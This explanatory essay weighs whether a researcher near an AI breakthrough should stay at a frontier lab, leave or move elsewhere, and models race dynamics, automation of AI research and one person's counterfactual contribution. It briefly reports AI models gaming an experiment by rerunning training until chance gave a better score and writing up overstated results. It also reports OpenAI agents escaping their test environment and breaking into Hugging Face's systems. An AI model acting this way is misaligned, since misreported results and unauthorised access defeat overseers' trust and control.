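# Staying at or leaving an AI lab close to a decisive breakthrough: judging what one researcher changes

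## The choice and how it is judged

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Some researchers at these companies believe that one of the labs, perhaps their own, will soon reach a decisive breakthrough, meaning an advance that would give its owner a lasting lead. The advance they have in mind is usually AI that can carry out AI research itself. If they are right, it matters a lot where they work until then. One researcher may reason that their lab is the most careful and needs as much help as possible, while a colleague with the same information may conclude that helping any of the labs is a mistake.

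The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has surveyed people with expertise on the question several times and concludes that "it's complicated". Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) describes some jobs at these companies as possibly the best thing a person could do about AI risk, and others as possibly very harmful. Much of the complication comes from treating several questions as one, so it helps to separate them.

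### Two kinds of work

Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes models more powerful, such as training larger models on more data or improving their design and training algorithms. Safety work is research and engineering meant to keep models from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and protecting a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft. Labs also employ people who sell, recruit and raise money. 80,000 Hours groups most of those jobs with capabilities work because their main effect is to help the company succeed and so go faster.

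The line between safety and capabilities research is blurry. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the better-rated ones, is widely considered an alignment technique. It also made models far more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people disagree sharply about which research does. A job title with "safety" in it therefore doesn't settle whether the work reduces risk.

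### Why a breakthrough might settle the competition

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing the code, running the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean). AI already does much of the engineering. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. It could also match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it lagged well behind them in judging which goals to pursue. In September the company said that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) explain in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that "leading" here means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt,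 with people still supervising.

The extreme of this trend is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The argument that such a system would end the competition is roughly as follows. Today a lab's pace depends heavily on its researchers, and a rival can hire people who are about as good. Once AI does the research, a lab's pace depends on how good its best AI is at research, and the leading lab has the best one. That AI produces a better successor sooner than rivals' systems do, so the lead grows at an increasing rate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) concludes from this reasoning that even a small lead when recursive self-improvement begins could become insurmountable. The competition would then be winner-take-all, meaning that most of the value goes to whoever finishes first, even by a small margin.

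*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers the possibility that years of advances would fit into months or less. If, for illustration, a year's worth of progress took one month, a rival six months behind would trail by what had been six years of progress.

All of this assumes that nothing else holds the leader back, but Favaro and Clark say shortages of chips and energy might. They also cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic has already run into a version of this, since people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether such a runaway process is possible, when it might come and how dangerous it would be. A researcher weighing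 a career move should probably assign the decisive breakthrough a probability rather than assume it will happen.

### The options

"Stay or quit" leaves out most of what such a person could do:

- Stay in the same job.
- Stay at the lab but change roles, say from capabilities work to safety or security.
- Join a rival lab that seems more careful, or that offers more influence over how it behaves.
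- Found a new lab. Seven OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic in 2021, in part over differences about safety.
- Join an organisation that studies or oversees frontier models without racing to build them. This could be a non-profit such as METR or Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous capabilities, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or a think tank such as RAND.
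- Leave and speak publicly about the risks, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026 after, PBS reported, three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The value of staying depends on what the researcher would do instead. According to 80,000 Hours, a safety researcher who works outside the labs gives up access to stronger models, more computing power, better information and some of the best collaborators. But working outside carries less risk of doing harm, or of drifting towards colleagues' views. Government bodies can't match the labs' pay, so they find it harder to recruit, and each good recruit may count for more there.

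### What one person changes

Comparing these options requires a measure of what a person adds. The usual measure is counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happens if the person does a job and what would happen if they did not.

MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, describes Sophie, who takes a job as a doctor with a charity in the developing world and saves ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she had turned this one down, the charity would have hired the next candidate, who would have saved nine. Sophie's counterfactual contribution is therefore one life a week. Her replaceability, meaning how far and how soon someone else would supply the same work, accounts for the other nine. If the charity had misjudged the candidates and the runner-up would have saved eleven, Sophie's contribution would be minus one life a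 week, and nobody at the clinic would have any reason to notice.

The subtraction is harder outside a textbook. The runner-up who takes Sophie's post leaves another post empty, somebody else fills that one, and so on. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) calls this the iteration effect and argues that a proper analysis has to count every step. There may also be no runner-up. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (Todd, 2015) points out that when someone turns down a skilled job, the post often stays empty because there is no suitable substitute. In that case Sophie's contribution is close to ten. For a rare specialist at a frontier lab, much of the disagreement is about whether the answer is closer to one or ten.

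The same reasoning applies to harm. MacAskill imagines Sophie as an engineer at a petrochemical company whose emissions speed up climate change. If she declined the job, someone else would take it, so her working there makes things worse only if more carbon dioxide enters the air with her in the job than with her replacement. Someone can therefore think the company is bad for the world and still think that her working there does no damage.

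80,000 Hours guesses that securing a frontier lab's powerful systems against theft is useful however irresponsible the company is, but that doing its public relations is not. Conversely, a lab might be good for the world overall and still be the wrong place for a given researcher, because a better candidate wanted the post or because the researcher would achieve more at a government institute.

80,000 Hours is rightly wary of the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. A job offer is some evidence that the lab expects this person to do the work better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, doing it better does more harm. The labs' high salaries and quick hiring also suggest that talent is scarce, so adding a researcher probably increases the amount of research done.

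*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against joining a lab at all, because no lab has a workable approach to aligning AI that is smarter than people and one more researcher won't improve the odds by much. The conclusion needs both the claim about the labs and the claim about the researcher. But a researcher who contributes too little to make a lab noticeably safer may also contribute too little to make it noticeably more dangerous, unless labs are much better at turning extra staff into capability than into safety. The post does offer a reason to think they are, which is that the leading labs devote most of their resources to capability.

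### The effects to estimate

Anyone who wants to express a contribution to an AI race in lives per week has to estimate who will finish first, when, how safely, and what everyone else will do in response, because nobody can measure that figure directly.

A strong researcher makes their lab a little more likely to win. Whether that is good depends on which lab would have won otherwise. The conditional risk is the chance of catastrophe given that somebody has reached the breakthrough. If it is the same at both labs, changing which one wins does not change the danger. Those who stay to help a careful lab win are therefore betting that the conditional risk is lower there than at its rivals. Fortune (2026), reporting on Coxon's resignation, described the theory behind that bet, which is that no rival will act as responsibly, so the careful company has the best chance of working out how to build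 very powerful AI safely.

The same researcher may also bring the breakthrough forward, which leaves everybody less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours treats this as a powerful reason to avoid most jobs at these companies. It also acknowledges the counterargument that if research slows while the world's stock of chips keeps growing, progress could later come in a faster and more dangerous burst (a "hardware overhang"). Whether speeding up research does harm or good is therefore open to dispute, but a presumption against it seems reasonable while no one knows how to make such systems safe.

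Safety work aims to reduce the conditional risk. It helps directly only if the lab that uses it wins, so even a brilliant technique may do nothing if a losing lab keeps it to itself. But some practices spread to other labs. In the summer of 2023, Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules for releasing more powerful models safely. Within about a year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had created similar frameworks, apparently under its influence.

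Other people's reactions are the hardest part to estimate, and they can cancel out the other effects of the choice. A rival that sees itself falling behind may hurry, and formal models of racing examine this possibility in detail. The rival may also pick up the departing researcher's ideas through leaks or publication. On the other hand, labs compete for the same limited talent, chips and investment, so one lab's gain can be another's loss, with little change in the overall pace. Favaro and Clark judge that even a whole lab pausing on its own would mostly change who the front-runner is. If so, one employee who stops working may slow the race by less than the amount of work they would have done.

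### Three people at Lab A

An example with made-up figures helps to keep these effects apart. Lab A has 2,000 research staff, 100 working on safety and 1,900 on capabilities. It is level with its competitor, Lab B, and a lead of about six months would matter. Three of Lab A's employees are deciding what to do: an ordinary capabilities researcher, a safety researcher, and an exceptional research leader whose judgement guides the work of many others.

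Headcount gives a crude first estimate of what one researcher changes. In the illustrative figures, the ordinary researcher is about 0.05% of the capabilities staff, while the safety researcher is 1% of the safety staff, a share nineteen times as large. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours made a similar calculation for the whole field. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add about one part in 6,000. The adviser thought this addition was much smaller than the good a safety-minded person could do later with what they had learned.

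But a researcher's share of the staff doesn't measure their share of the results. The sum leaves out whether Lab A would refill the post, and with whom. It also treats researchers as interchangeable, which is roughly tolerable for the first of the three but plainly wrong for the last, the research leader, who is one of 2,000 staff at Lab A but decides which experiments hundreds of colleagues run. As AI takes over more of the coding and testing, more of the remaining human contribution lies in decisions of that sort.

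## Testing whether the race has one winner and the lab is close to winning

A researcher may believe both that whoever finishes first takes nearly everything and that their own lab is about to finish first. These beliefs need separate tests. A lab could be weeks from automating its research, but if two rivals did the same within the month, finishing first would be worth little.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. It measures what is at stake with a number called the winner's advantage, or W. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so the race is winner-take-all when W = 1 and the finishing order makes no difference when W = 0. W can also describe a race between companies, although they compete for profit and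 influence rather than geopolitical supremacy.

### How a small lead could grow

The argument for a W close to 1 depends on the loop described earlier, in which AI speeds up the research that produces its successor. The first lab to enter the loop speeds up while its rival still works at the old pace.

Suppose Lab A is three months ahead of Lab B, rather than level with it as in the running example, when Lab A's AI becomes good enough to double the lab's research rate. (These figures are illustrative.) Over the next three months, Lab A makes as much progress as it used to make in six. Lab B makes three months' worth and reaches the point where its own rate doubles. The gap is now six months of progress at the old pace. If each lab's rate doubles only once, the gap stays at six months because both labs are again moving at the same speed. But if each lab's rate keeps doubling every three months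 after its first doubling, the gap keeps doubling too.

| Months since Lab A's first doubling | Lab A's progress (months at the old pace) | Lab B's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| 9 | 45 | 21 | 24 |

Lab B reaches each step three months after Lab A, so the lead in time stays the same, but those three months represent a growing difference in capability. Lab A is the only winner if three months with a far better AI are enough to do something Lab B can't undo, such as buying up the available chips or taking most of the market. Otherwise, Lab B reaches the same capability three months later and competes.

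Repeated doublings are also hard to achieve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Progress comes from larger training runs and better methods. If each used to supply half of it, and training runs keep growing at their old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total. Finding those methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she thinks sustaining a doubled pace may now take about ten times the labour.

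Researchers disagree about how large a productivity gain is needed to double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up labour about fivefold would be enough. If a doubling takes less labour, the leader reaches its next one sooner. But the follower may close some of the gap, because it is still working through easier ideas while the leader has to find harder ones.

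The Decoder describes Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, in which computing power is the only limit on the pace of progress. In that scenario, a rival with many more chips might overtake a lab with slightly better methods.

### What would leave the loser with a share

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof the same day, according to a blog post that month by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A company can hold back a finished result until a rival publishes, so the dates don't prove that both labs finished at the same time. But OpenAI wasn't months behind. If automated AI research arrived like this, the winner would have it to itself for only a few days. W would then be close to 0, unless a few days were enough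 to make the lead permanent.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also give rivals and customers much of what the leader has, which limits what it can charge. The best of them are Chinese and are some months behind the leading American models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expects competition from open source to hold prices below the value the models provide. Open-weight models lower W a lot while progress is steady, but much less if a few months come to represent years of progress. The leaders are also further ahead than their public models show. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI revealed in September that an unreleased model, more powerful than its new GPT-6 Astra, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

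Methods spread through publications, leaks, spying and hiring. Each method that Lab B copies saves it work that Lab A had to do, which shortens the calendar lead and lowers W. OpenRSI, a project with partners at several American universities, is building open environments in which AI agents practise developing models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any national advantage short-lived. The labs act as if their methods would help competitors. When the non-profit METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed information that it said could speed up other developers.

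Governments may also prevent the winner from keeping its advantage. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to an October Lawfare article on AI model licensing. A government with that power could also demand access to a decisive breakthrough or make the lab share it, and either would lower W. It could instead protect one lab from competition, which would raise W. If it took the breakthrough for itself, the race between companies would matter less and the race between states more.

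For today's products, W is probably well below 1, since several companies sell models of similar quality. It is harder to guess whether W would jump once AI did most of the research. A researcher can average over the possibilities. If a fast loop with W = 0.95 and a slower one with W = 0.45 seem equally likely, the average is 0.7. The running example uses this illustrative figure from here on, so the lab that loses gets 30% of the value of winning.

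### Whether the breakthrough is near

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this measure as one that other companies could also publish. The measure builds on a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that split a frontier lab's work into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings for the 26% estimate.

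The share of the work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but this share doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller if people spend the saved time checking its work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly near complete by the end of that year. Progress could easily be slower than this if the remaining tasks are the hardest.

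In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern shows that AI can take over substantial pieces of research once somebody has specified them, but not how much faster OpenAI is advancing. OpenAI also chose both the definition and the measurements. It warns that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress behind the growth in code and experiments, and people still decide which ideas to pursue.

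METR came closer to measuring the pace itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that a composite benchmark score was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found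 no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

So the doubling in the table above may already have happened at one lab. But outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Scores on tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to performance on messier work. And METR studied only one company from the inside, so its result doesn't show whether Anthropic is getting further ahead. If OpenAI's pace doubled at about the same time, the gap between them might not have widened. Google seems less far along. FutureSearch notes that the company's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its warning thresholds for automated AI research as not reached.

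An employee may know more than the public does. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that it had passed that mark, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

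Epoch AI tested whether AI models can replace human researchers, not just speed them up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, without internet access. Their task was to invent a new post-training technique, a way of improving a model after its initial training on large amounts of data. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed technique in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique.

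On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it slowed training a lot, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look stronger than they were. The paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but they still didn't fully match its results, which suggests that implementing a known idea is also difficult for them.

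This was one task with a limited budget, and the benchmark was a human idea that had already succeeded. Most human researchers given the same assignment might fail too. But the finding fits *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a report on two case studies. In each, agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

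This is consistent with METR, because AI can double a lab's pace by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the ideas. But as long as they do, a rival can catch up by hiring good people, so the argument for a single winner is weaker than under full automation.

Forecasts of full automation vary a lot. Todd told Qureshi, in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in May 2026, that several forecasters with strong records gave it a 10% chance of happening that year. He also cited Jack Clark's estimate of 60% by the end of 2028. Forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress as well as overestimated it. Mowshowitz points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, judges the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated AI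 research and warns that an extreme runaway could be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Anyone who is certain whether the breakthrough will come this year is overconfident.

### Whether a pause hands victory to someone else

Many people who think the breakthrough is both near and dangerous still oppose stopping because they expect rivals to carry on. Axios reported that in September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause on the grounds that China would not join it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, made a similar case against a ban on superintelligence, citing the Chinese company Alibaba's announcement of a superintelligence plan with more than $53 billion of investment. Anthropic makes a similar argument about labs, saying that a pause by one would mainly change who leads.

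The two versions involve different rivals. If Lab A stopped alone, Lab B would benefit first, and it may well be in the same country. If every American lab stopped, Chinese labs would need time to catch up. If they kept their current pace, a three-month pause would halve a six-month lead, a serious loss that would still leave the American labs ahead.

Roussel and colleagues question whether racing is always in a state's own interest, because losing control of superintelligence would harm both sides, whichever built it. They call that harm C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, and put the probability of losing control in a race at 15%, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

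A calculation simpler than their model shows how this changes the incentives. Suppose two evenly matched rivals have both paused, and one could guarantee a win by breaking the pause. Breaking it is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Keeping it gives an even chance of a safe win or a safe loss, which is worth 1 − W/2. Keeping the pause is better when C is greater than (W/2 − 0.15)/0.15. This threshold is about 2.3 when W = 1, and about 1.3 at the example's W of 0.7. Anyone who thinks the catastrophe could be human extinction will probably put C far above both thresholds.

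However, this assumes that the other side has paused too. In the full model, two nearly level rivals who don't fear catastrophe enough will race, and no other outcome is stable. If they fear it more, both would rather pause together than race together, but each worries about being the only one to stop. In other cases, the leader pauses and the laggard races on to overtake it. Bessent therefore describes one possible situation, and whether states are in it depends on what they believe about the danger and about each other. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's own proposal is a pause that several labs in several countries could verify.

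Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, that an American sprint could provoke it into racing, and that the United States might then lose. OpenAI paused some of its frontier development in 2026 after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A partial pause after an accident is much less than an agreement to stop, but it shows that a leading lab can hold back without waiting for its competitors.

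The argument that rivals won't stop is a strong objection to one lab pausing alone, but a much weaker one to a pause that everyone can check. It has very little bearing on a single resignation, which doesn't pause anything. Staff at every lab can also make the argument equally well, so a researcher can't use it to decide which lab to help.

### What to estimate

A researcher can put rough numbers on W, on the lead and on the chance that their lab finishes first.

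If W is low, helping one lab win achieves little, and work that benefits every lab, such as published safety research or outside testing, looks better. Even then, a catastrophe at any lab could harm everyone. If W is high, who wins matters much more, and the case for helping an unusually careful lab gets stronger, but its rivals also have more reason to cut corners.

A lab's lead is best measured in calendar months, minus the time a rival could save by copying its work. In the example, Labs A and B are level, so a small contribution could decide which of them wins. If Lab A were a year ahead, another capabilities researcher would mostly bring the breakthrough forward and hardly affect who won. Lab A could also use some of that lead to proceed more cautiously, which would give its safety staff more time. If Lab A were a year behind, a safety researcher might do more good at the leading lab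 or at an organisation that tests the leading lab's models.

The chance of finishing first limits how much safety work inside one lab can do. With two level labs and no other serious contender, Lab A's chance is 50%. Suppose a technique that only Lab A uses cuts its conditional risk by two percentage points. The overall risk then falls by one point. If Lab A's chance were 10%, the same technique would be worth 0.2 points, and publishing it might do far more good. (These figures are illustrative too.)

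Lab A's employees see their own unreleased models but not Lab B's, so they can easily overrate their lab's position. If employees at both labs think their own lab has a 70% chance of winning, at least one group is wrong. The labs' ranking can also change before the race ends. According to Todd, Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and revenue pays for the chips both labs need.

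## Estimating what one researcher adds

A rough estimate of a researcher's counterfactual contribution to a lab's progress multiplies three numbers:

1. the researcher's share of the lab's research labour
2. the weight of labour, as against computing power, in the lab's progress
3. the part of the work that a replacement would not restore

The ordinary capabilities researcher at Lab A supplies 1/2,000 of the labour, or 0.05%. Suppose labour has a weight of 0.4, meaning that 1% more research labour produces 0.4% more progress. If nobody took over the work, the lab would lose 0.02% of a year's progress, or about an hour and three-quarters.

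If the post stays empty for three months and the successor then does 80% as much, Lab A loses all of the work for a quarter of the year and a fifth of it for the rest, or 40% of the year's work. That leaves about 0.03 of a day, or 42 minutes. These figures and those in the table are illustrative. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the replacement.

| What happens to the post | Work lost in the first year | Progress lost (days) |
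|---|---|---|
| An equally good successor starts at once | 0% | 0 |
| Empty for 3 months, then 80% restored | 40% | 0.03 |
| Empty for 9 months, then 50% restored | 87.5% | 0.06 |
| Never filled | 100% | 0.07 |
| Empty for 3 months, then a successor who does 150% as much | −12.5% | −0.01 |

In the last row, the lab is better off without the researcher, like the charity whose runner-up would have saved more lives than Sophie.

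If Lab A is equally likely to finish at any time from six months before Lab B to six months after it, the researcher's 0.03 of a day changes Lab A's chance of winning by about 1 in 12,500.

### Average and marginal contributions

Dividing a year's progress equally among Lab A's 2,000 staff gives an average contribution of 0.18 of a day each. The marginal contribution, which is what the lab would lose if one of them left and was not replaced, is only 0.07 of a day. It is smaller because colleagues can use the computing time that the researcher would have used, and a sensible manager would drop the least promising project, even if someone else was working on it.

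Researchers also duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this "stepping-on-toes" effect in a model of AI research, so doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. For illustration, if 1% more effort produced only 0.7% more progress, the researcher's marginal contribution would fall from 0.07 to 0.05 of a day.

The marginal figure is the right one for a single career decision, but it understates the effect of a mass resignation, because each departure reduces progress more when fewer people are left. With a weight of 0.4, the marginal contributions of a thousand researchers, half of Lab A's staff, add up to 20% of its progress, but losing them all at once would reduce progress by about 24%.

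### Labour against computing power

Nobody has measured the weight of labour directly, so estimates start from what labs spend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a lab splits its budget to get the most research, each input's weight equals its share of the spending. At the best split, the last dollar spent on staff buys as much research as the last dollar spent on chips, because otherwise the lab would move money between them. If staff take 40% of the budget, 1% more staff costs 0.4% of the budget and buys 0.4% more research.

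Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research and development and $2.9 billion on staff. That gives labour a weight of 0.41, which the example rounds to 0.4. But the $2.9 billion covers all staff, including salespeople, so the weight of research staff should be lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models.

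Anthropic's more recent accounts imply an even lower estimate. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports a cost of $107,000 per worker each month. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers the first half of the year, so that expense averages about $4.5 billion a quarter. Staff would then be about 28% of the total, and the researcher's contribution without a replacement would be 0.05 of a day. The comparison is rough because the infrastructure expense probably includes running Claude for customers, which isn't research.

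Spending shares are also misleading when a lab can't get as many chips or good researchers as it wants. If chips are scarce, an extra chip is worth more than it costs, so labour's true weight is below its share of the budget. If good researchers are scarce, labour's true weight is above its share.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily labs can use one in place of the other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how far each company shifted towards computing power as it became cheaper relative to staff. If the elasticity is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is near 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

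Their simpler model gives an elasticity of 2.58. Testing an idea near the frontier takes more chips as AI models grow, so their second model uses the number of such experiments a lab can run in place of its raw computing power. With the same data, it gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0 and supports the opposite conclusion.

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and some of their inputs were guesses. They assumed, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every lab's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

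For one departure from a lab with a sensible mix of people and chips, the elasticity makes little difference unless it is close to 0. If it is exactly 0 and the lab has no people or chips to spare, a departure would leave some chips idle and the lab would lose the full 0.18 of a day. An extra recruit would add nothing, because they would have no chips to use.

An employee can get some idea of which case applies from whether their team usually waits for people or for chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs survey their managers, asking how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

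### Unequal researchers and very large pay offers

This calculation still measures a researcher's share of labour by headcount, but research output is very uneven. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, note that publications, funding and citations are extremely concentrated among a few scientists. Some of this reflects who gets the credit, since the head of a laboratory is often named on everything it produces. Still, it would be surprising if AI researchers were all about equally good.

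When ability is unequal, the best researchers contribute more and may also be harder to replace. In a 2019 post on how replaceable the top candidates in a large hiring round are, 80,000 Hours concluded that the answer flips depending on how ability is distributed among applicants.

The gap between the best applicant and the runner-up depends on how productivity is distributed. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and their productivity follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best applicant will be only about 3% more productive than the runner-up. But if productivity follows a distribution with a long tail of exceptional people (a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2), the best will typically be about 40% more productive than the runner-up, however many people apply. The runner-up would replace about 97% of the best applicant's output in the first case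 and about 70% in the second. In practice the difference is likely to be smaller, because interviews are imperfect and the employer may not hire the best applicant.

Pay offers suggest that some companies believe in the long tail. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Sanders and Schneier's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (2026). That is $62.5 million a year, about 49 times the average cost of an Anthropic employee in Kabir's figures. If pay were proportional to contribution, a researcher paid 49 times as much as Lab A's ordinary researchers would add about three and a half days of progress a year.

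A pay offer reflects what the company expects to gain, which can differ greatly from what the researcher adds to research. Part of the offer may be for keeping them away from a competitor, and bidding wars also depend on how freely researchers move between labs. Companies can also overestimate a researcher, and the highest bidder is likely to be the one that has overestimated them most.

Pay can also understate a researcher's contribution. Sanders and Schneier cite studies in which researchers accept roughly 20% less pay for industry jobs that let them publish than for comparable jobs that don't. A safety researcher who cares about the work may similarly accept less than the work is worth.

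Sanders and Schneier think the companies are mistaken to bet on individuals. They cite a study of scientific publishing from 1900 to 2011 in which papers by larger teams had more impact, and another showing that Nobel laureates have been publishing with ever larger teams. This is good evidence that important research needs many people, but not that those people are interchangeable. A team of hundreds may depend heavily on whoever chooses its direction, and at Lab A that person is the research leader.

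### AI agents taking over the work

AI agents are changing all three numbers in the calculation. If agents did as much of Lab A's research as its people do, the ordinary researcher's share of the labour would fall from 1/2,000 to 1/4,000, halving their contribution. If agents instead made every researcher twice as productive, each person's share would stay the same.

A third possibility is that people matter more for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research as a collection of tasks that all need doing, a growing share of which AI can do. Once the automated tasks take little time or money, the pace depends on the tasks that still need people. Each person working on those has a larger effect than before, until AI can do them too. The research leader would then add more than somebody who mainly writes code.

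The evidence doesn't yet settle which effect is larger. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, but add that such figures are hard to interpret. They also quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Coding agents now do some of a lab's labour, so headcount is becoming a worse measure of how much labour the lab has.

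Agents may also make people easier to replace. If they could do half of the ordinary researcher's work while the post was empty, the loss would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 of a day. (This figure is illustrative.)

An hour's gain would still be an hour once AI was improving itself, just as Lab A's three-month lead stayed at three months. The gain may even shrink while progress depends on adding chips and staff, as it still seems to, because a bigger lab can make up an hour's lost work in less than an hour. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without extra chips or staff if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, and it has been rising.

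### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Ordinary departures are a poor guide to what a person contributed, because people often leave projects that are already going badly. Sudden deaths avoid most of this problem. Azoulay and colleagues studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. They followed 5,267 of the scientists' coauthors at US medical schools and compared them with similar researchers whose eminent coauthors had lived.

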